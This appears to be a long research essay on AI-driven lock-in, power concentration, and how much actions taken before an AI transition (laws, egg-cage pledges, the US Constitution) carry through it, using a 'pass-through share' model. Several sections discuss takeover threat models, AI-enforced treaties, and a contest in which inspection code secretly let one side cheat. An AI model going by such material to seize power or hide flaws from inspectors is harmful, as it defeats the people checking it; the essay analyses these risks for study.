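MacAskill accepts that owners might trade star systems, but expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one. This seems right, since a group that starts with nothing has little to offer in exchange. Trade might move star systems to new owners without giving everyone a share of the wealth. Standard Oil is weak evidence about a world without effective courts, because the American government broke the company up.

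There might not be much trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if two groups both want as many resources as possible, value each extra unit as much as the last and don't mind waiting, whatever one gains the other must lose. Goldstein and Salib reply that both can gain by specialising. For example, one civilisation could develop better engines while the other developed better computers. The universe's expansion puts more resources out of reach every year, so both would have a reason to cooperate.

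Distance also makes it harder to keep all settlements following one set of values. If a settlement is 10,000 light years away, a question and its answer take at least 20,000 years, so nobody at the centre can correct a mistake quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 settlements independently has a 1% chance of abandoning the original values over some long period. The chance that all of them keep those values is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

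However, on average about 990 of the 1,000 would still have the original values. If defence is easy, the ten that changed could not conquer the others, so most of the original lock-in would survive. If attack is easy, even one settlement that became more aggressive could eventually replace many of its neighbours. So distance makes perfect uniformity very unlikely, but early values could still survive.

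### How concentrated was AI in late 2026?

In late 2026, no company or country was close to having the most capable AI to itself. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 when it appeared in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while three leading closed models scored 53. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

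*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a closed model had first reached the open-weight model's score. Epoch AI has also compared general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) looked at cybersecurity.

| Open-weight models compared | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
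| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best overall on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, best American model on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Best models since January 2026, on average (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, best model for cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gaps could be larger. Still, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Wide access to such tools makes it harder for one group to monopolise cyber power. It could also give governments a reason to expand surveillance, as MacAskill expects.

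Computing power was much more concentrated than models. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good models and ran them with similar efficiency, the United States could run roughly seven copies for every Chinese one. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, but it also gives China a strong reason to develop its own chips.

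Competition between companies doesn't provide much protection against lock-in if one government can control them all. If new laws gave the American or British government the power to inspect and block advanced models, a company would find it harder to prepare a takeover in secret. But whoever ran the government would gain more control over AI, so the risk of lock-in would depend heavily on whether courts and legislatures could restrain them.

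### When a short lead could be decisive

A three-month lead is small at the present pace of AI progress but could become enormous if progress accelerated. Suppose a follower stays three months behind. If AI capability, however one measures it, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as capable.

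Karnofsky thinks being first by a few months could be equivalent to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. For three months to be worth 250 years, progress would have to speed up 1,000 times. With the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic, three months would produce only six months of progress. So the argument depends on a far greater acceleration than anyone had measured by late 2026.

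The follower's delay might also shrink, for example if it stole the leader's models or used similar AI to speed up its own research. But Raschka's figures show no clear sign of this so far. Several leading open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 in 2024 to Amazon Ergo in December 2026, were two to six months behind at release. If that delay stays about the same while progress speeds up, the gap in ability will grow.

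A leader would also have to turn better software into physical power before others caught up. Building factories, robots and missile defences might take years even with excellent designs. Nuclear weapons make conquest harder still. Assadi points out that nuclear-armed North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output, but much more than a twentieth of its political influence. A new defence against nuclear missiles could remove this protection, so a short lead would be most dangerous if it quickly produced one.

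Assadi uses the Industrial Revolution to show that even moderate acceleration could shift power. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar change could take the United States or China from about 15% to perhaps 95%. The 95% figure may be too high, because a country that started at 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76%. That might still be enough for dominance, but several countries could speed up at nearly the same time, and then none would gain much on the others.

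### Treaties and lasting balances of power

Lock-in might not need a single ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers, and MacAskill describes how two countries could make a treaty binding. They would design all their military and police AI to obey it, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. Both could benefit by avoiding war.

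Such a treaty could solve what economists call a commitment problem. Suppose two countries both believe that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could save lives by giving the first country 60% of the territory instead of fighting. But the extra land might make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. If AI systems reliably enforced the original division, the second country could accept it safely.

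The difficulty is building an enforcer that enemies can trust. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The code had to look sound to expert judges while secretly letting one side cheat. The winning program could make the detector accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A treaty-enforcing AI would be far more complicated than this detector, and each side would have a stronger reason to hide something in it.

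Goldstein and Salib ask why countries would want a permanent agreement, when contracts and laws let people make commitments of different lengths. A country that expected to become weaker might want to fix its share now, but one that expected to become stronger would prefer to wait. Permanent treaties therefore seem most likely when neither side knows who will be ahead later and both fear losing everything. Otherwise, governments might prefer treaties that expire after a few decades.

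MacAskill has suggested international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that no single set of values takes over. Hanson replies that a central body strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself become the dominant power that MacAskill fears.

A balance could also last without any treaty if every power were much better at defence than attack. Each could then keep its own values permanently, and the world's mix of values would depend on which powers existed when the balance began. If there were five powers, each with an independent 5% chance of collapsing in any century, there would be about an 8% chance that all five would last a thousand years and a 99% chance that at least one would. A permanent division of the world among the same powers is therefore much less likely than the survival of some of their values.

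## Do actions taken before the AI transition still matter after it?

If a lasting balance of power ever begins, an action taken today could influence the distant future by changing who holds power at that moment, even if all its other effects have faded. The bottleneck claim is that earlier actions have long-run effects mainly through what they change in the AI transition.

MacAskill (2020) makes a version of the bottleneck claim in a footnote to *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He notes that people who live before a lock-in event can still have great influence if they prevent extinction or shape the values of those alive when it happens. If the claim is right, a teacher whose pupil goes on to write the rules for a leading AI company is likely to matter in a thousand years, while an equally inspiring teacher whose pupil designs bridges is not.

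### A formula with two periods

Suppose an effect starts at size E₀ and fades at a yearly rate r₀ until the transition, which comes T years from now. A share q of what is left then survives the transition and fades at a new rate, r₁. This share is the pass-through share. The total effect is:

E₀ × [(1 − e^(−r₀T)) / r₀ + q × e^(−r₀T) / r₁]

The first term is the total effect before the transition, and the second is the total effect after it. In the earlier example of a 50-year half-life and a transition in ten years, the first term is 9.3 effect-years if E₀ is 1. The second term varies enormously.

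| Share that passes through (q) | Half-life after the transition | Effect-years after the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 years | 6.3 |
| 100% | 50 years | 63 |
| 1% | 50 years | 0.6 |
| 1% | 693,000 years (a loss of one in a million a year) | about 8,700 |
| 0.001% | 693,000 years | 8.7 |

An effect that loses 99% of its strength at the transition but hardly fades afterwards has a total more than 500 times that of an effect that survives the transition intact and then fades with a five-year half-life. The first effect's total depends much less on the date of the transition than on q, the share of the effect that survives it. If the transition came in 30 years instead of ten, the total would fall from 8,700 to about 6,600, whereas if q were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would fall to 870.

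The later decay rate depends on whether lock-in is possible, so the remaining unknown is q, the expected ratio of an action's effect after the transition to its effect before. A q of 0.01 can mean a certain loss of 99% of the effect or a 1% chance that all of it survives, since both give the same expected total. q can also be negative, if the transition reverses the effect, or greater than 1, if the transition amplifies it. During industrialisation, q was negative for the early wealth of many colonies and well above 1 for the effect of colonial institutions on income.

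Those examples show how widely q can vary, but we can't infer its value for AI from them. That value depends on whether the things that carry an effect still exist after the transition and still make a difference.

### What could carry an effect through?

An action could affect who leads in AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that whoever builds superintelligence will have to decide whose instructions it follows, and that the project's governing board will probably give itself the final say. If the AI then did nearly all the world's work, the company or country in charge could gradually become something like a world government. A company board's voting rules might then matter far more than the people who wrote them expected.

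Other countries could gain influence through the chip supply chain. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or essential chipmaking equipment, and new factories take years to build. These countries would therefore have bargaining power early in the transition, and a government that builds a chip factory now could have more influence later.

Developers also influence how AI systems behave. Leaders will probably rely on AI advisers during the transition, and MacAskill wants these advisers to challenge selfish or careless plans, as a good human adviser would. But a change to today's models matters later only if it carries over to their successors. This could happen if companies reuse the documents that describe how a model should behave, or train new models on text from old ones. Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*,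 warn that companies could instead switch to unrelated training methods, or remove a behaviour because customers dislike it. Competition might also matter more than values. A farmer who cares about animals can still struggle to treat them well if other farmers charge less.

Ownership could also carry effects through the transition, especially ownership of resources in space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so MacAskill thinks a country or company that claimed the solar system's resources first could outgrow everyone else without fighting. But *Dos Capital* and *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, both question whether present property rights would survive. If they didn't, q would be close to zero for a fortune saved to spend after the transition.

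Laws and treaties could matter through details that seem unimportant now. The Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies hold vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system. Governments might accept such a clause fairly easily today because those claims seem so remote.

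Whether humanity survives is the most obvious influence on what comes afterwards, but preventing extinction may add less long-run value than it seems to, because others could replace us. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50% and independent, there would be a 75% chance that someone replaced us. Preventing extinction would then add only a quarter as much value as it would if nobody could replace us, assuming the replacements were as good as us. The reduction would be larger if their civilisations were better than ours, and there would be no reduction if their civilisations were worthless.

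### The example of the American founders

The United States Constitution shows how a decision made long before the AI transition might still matter after it. The founders wrote liberal ideas into it, and those ideas have lasted for more than two centuries in a modified but recognisable form. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence, AI systems might enforce institutions based on the same ideas. The founders would then have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have preferred.

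Suppose there is a 50% chance that the United States leads, a 20% chance that it then sets up AI-enforced institutions, and a 30% chance that those institutions keep the founders' ideas. These invented numbers give a q of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. If the surviving effect then faded by one millionth each year, each unit of the founders' influence that remained at the transition would produce 30,000 effect-years.

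The framers of the US Constitution had less influence than it appears if liberal institutions would have become powerful without them. Similar ideas were spreading in Britain and France. It's also hard to call any influence they have on the AI transition a successful plan, since they knew nothing about AI. The original Constitution protected slavery, and it survived partly because later generations could amend it.

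Thomas Jefferson, one of the American founders, told James Madison that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. An AI-enforced constitution might preserve many of Jefferson's liberal values but violate his principle that constitutions should expire.

### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which shows how tight he thinks the bottleneck is. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Both outcomes are 50 away from the mean, so the variance is 50², or 2,500.

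Now suppose that by 2100 people will know whether the chance of the good outcome is 79% or 21%. In both cases the remaining variance is 0.79 × 0.21 × 100², or about 1,660, roughly a third lower than at an even chance. So a fall of this size is like moving from an even chance to odds of nearly four to one, for or against. That would be an extraordinary change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

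The estimate is MacAskill's judgement and doesn't come from historical data. It also isn't an estimate of q for any particular action. Events this century could settle much about the future even if a given charity, law or discovery had no influence on the result. To estimate q, we need to follow the particular thing that is supposed to last.

### Would a promise about eggs survive advanced AI?

Animal advocates have persuaded many food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Vaintrob and West recommend counting only the benefits these promises bring before AI transforms the world, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last longer.

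An analysis of campaigns in Poland by the group Anima International estimated that company commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West make a rough allowance for AI and lower this to nine years. If relevance declined at a constant rate, the shorter median would reduce the commitments' total effect by about three quarters.

In a comment on their review, the animal-welfare grantmaker Lewis Bollard objected that the promises would still be in force in some futures. He described six possible situations in 2050, using McDonald's as his example. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, assigned them rough probabilities.

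| Situation in 2050 | Does the promise still matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| People eat completely different food | No | 15% |
| The world changes radically and people no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| The world changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AI matters about as much as the internet | Yes | Practically zero |
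| There is no AGI | Yes | 15% |

Only the fourth row shows that such a promise can survive the AI transition. The last two rows are good reasons to keep working on these promises, but in those futures the transition hasn't happened. Dickens's figures leave about 5% for the third and fourth rows together, out of the 85% in which AI transforms the world, so by his estimate q for the promise is at most about 6%. Someone who expected slower or milder change would give a higher figure.

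West doubted that the promise would hold even if McDonald's survived. He pointed out that companies had already felt justified in abandoning their promises when egg prices rose by about 40%, and that replacing all their staff with robots would give them a better excuse. Michael St Jules replied that most people alive ten years after the transition would also have been alive before it, and would have many of the same tastes. But he also noted that they might be so rich that the extra cost of cage-free eggs no longer mattered, in which case the hens would be out of their cages but the old promise would have made little difference.

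The dispute also covers whether factory farming would last. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that factory farming could not coexist with truly transformative AI. If AI systems worked 100 times as fast as people, they could do 500 years of research in five years. With technology that advanced, a civilisation could easily grow meat from cells for less than it costs to raise an animal.

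*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, another post on the forum, replies that the same technology would make ordinary meat cheaper too. If a year's supply of animal meat cost $10 and cultivated meat cost $10.25, a rich consumer would buy the one they preferred. The post reports that only 13% of today's consumers would prefer cultivated meat. It gives an 80% chance that someone develops cultivated meat, and then a 40% chance that this or another animal-free method produces most of the world's meat. Multiplying these gives a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete.

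That estimate assumes that humans continue to exist much as they are now. One commenter objected that a company mining Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat, instead of making the planet habitable for people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who or what will make up most of the population after the transition. Even a future that suits people might not suit animals, and the EA Forum held its *AGI & Animals Debate Week* on this question in March 2026.

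If company promises have a low pass-through share, advocates might do better to look for rules that could last by accident. Vaintrob and West point out that the US Department of Agriculture is instructed to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems kept enforcing such a rule, animal farming could continue even after people stopped eating meat. Well-meant rules could also cause harm if they lasted. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth includes a right not to have one's genetic structure modified in harmful ways, and West worries that a permanent version could stop people from altering farm animals so that they feel less pain.

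None of this reduces the good a promise does before the transition. A hen that leaves its cage next year benefits whether or not McDonald's exists in 2050.

### How long will the first AI laws last?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses of AI, but in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

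Such delays are a bigger problem if the transition is close. A law can influence the transition only if it takes effect in time, and August 2028 is five months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Companies might still prepare for the duties, but they have less reason to if they expect another postponement.

The text of these laws could last a long time, as Section 230 has. But Congress could override the state laws, and a law can also lose its effect without being repealed. SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a developer who needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2029, so an equally capable new model would fall outside the law. Legislators can change the threshold, but they would have to keep doing so as the technology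 changed.

The specific duties in these laws therefore probably have a low pass-through share. The laws could have more lasting effects indirectly. The final version of New York's law borrowed heavily from California's, and a future national law or treaty might borrow from both. An early incident report could also lead a government to stop something dangerous during the transition, and the benefit could last even if the reporting rule didn't.

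A low pass-through share would be welcome if the first laws turned out to be mistaken. MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. The second deadline would come sooner if AI sped up. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took effect after another four years. The interim terms had helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

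### Could the transition turn a good effect into a bad one?

An action might have a large effect on the transition but in an unpredictable direction. Suppose an action has a 50.5% chance of a q of +5% and a 49.5% chance of a q of −5%. With the same 50-year half-life as before, and a later loss rate of one in a million per year, the effect after the transition is about +43,500 or −43,500 effect-years. The expected value is only 435, and it would be zero if the two chances were equal. The expected effect can therefore wash out even with a narrow bottleneck.

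Rapid change makes such predictions harder. In his 2020 paper, MacAskill argues that people who care about the long run have an advantage in stable times, when they can carry out long projects that others neglect. They lose much of that advantage if new technology keeps overturning their plans. Vaintrob and West think most attempts to influence the world after the transition are about as likely to do harm as good.

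MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that people already make judgements of this kind. If AI took over, it would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks preventing a takeover would improve the long-run future must believe that humans would shape that future better. He sees no good reason to accept that judgement while refusing to compare, for example, a US-dominated future with a China-dominated one.

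This shows that many longtermists aren't entirely sceptical about predicting the value of the future, but not that their predictions are good. It seems easier to compare human control with a takeover by AI that doesn't care about people than to compare two human governments whose policies could change many times.

Another reply is to choose actions that leave later people free to correct mistakes, such as passing temporary laws or delaying claims to distant star systems. But attempts to gain time can also go wrong. MacAskill suggests that a country with a large lead in AI would have room to slow down, but warns that relying on a single leading country makes dictatorship more likely.

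### What if there is no single transition?

AI might change the world in several steps, or so gradually that nobody could say when the transition happened. Vaintrob and West themselves ask whether it makes sense to talk about a single shift, since farming could change at a different time from the rest of the economy.

We can extend the formula to several steps by multiplying their pass-through shares. If an effect keeps half its strength at each of five steps, 0.5⁵, or about 3%, is left. For a gradual transition, q is the share that remains after a period of faster fading. If effects faded at a rate of 10% a year for 20 years, q would be e^(−0.1 × 20), or about 14%.

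Several transitions would weaken the case for acting now. Someone who acted just before the last of the five transitions would keep half of their effect, about 16 times as much as someone who acted before the first, and would also know more about what was coming. Early action would still be better if the first transition determined who could take part in the later ones. For example, if it gave one company control of nearly all AI, people who had waited might have no influence left.

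### Has every age thought itself decisive?

More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the neighbouring states at once, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes him to illustrate how easily people overrate the importance of their own time.

In his paper, MacAskill doubts that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as the expected good someone can do by spending resources directly instead of investing them. He argues that, before looking at the evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of the whole population, including people not yet born. If 100 trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million.

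To raise that chance to 10%, you would need evidence about 10 million times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial whose result is just significant at the 5% level provides a factor of about three. The arguments about AI are informal, so he thinks they are more likely to contain a mistake. People notice the events around them more than distant ones and look for arguments that support what they already want to do.

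He also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could not have made sensible guesses about how to help the distant future. We would probably prefer that such a person had saved their money for us to spend, and our descendants may wish we had saved ours for them.

Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the tiny starting probability depends on how MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill assumes that an enormous number of people will follow us, but many who think this century is decisive think so because humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1 million / 7.7 billion, or about one in 77,000. That is still small, but about 1,300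 times MacAskill's one in 100 million.

Mogensen also thinks the argument from growing knowledge depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing a society's values in other ways as direct spending. If people in 1600 could have shaped the values of later generations, then where that line falls determines whether they had much influence.

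MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given amount of resources is a large share of the total. Economic growth is also far too fast to continue indefinitely. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He considers this fast growth the best argument that the decisive period is now, because a decisive invention is more likely while technology is advancing quickly. But in 2020 he thought that period could easily come centuries later. The recent acceleration in AI makes an earlier date more plausible, and by 2025 he thought events with extremely lasting effects were fairly likely within our lifetimes.

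The bottleneck claim requires only that the transition will settle something important and that people can affect it beforehand, so it can be true even if we aren't the most influential people ever. MacAskill's argument for saving is still relevant to when people should act. At a return of 5% a year, money grows by 63% in ten years, and its owner may learn how to spend it better. But savings have to survive the transition, and they may not buy any influence afterwards. The argument therefore supports waiting until shortly before the transition more than it supports waiting until the transition is over.

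Li Si was at least partly right about his own moment. Qin had conquered its rivals by 221 BC. The dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, but a unified empire remained the aim of Chinese rulers for most of the next two thousand years.
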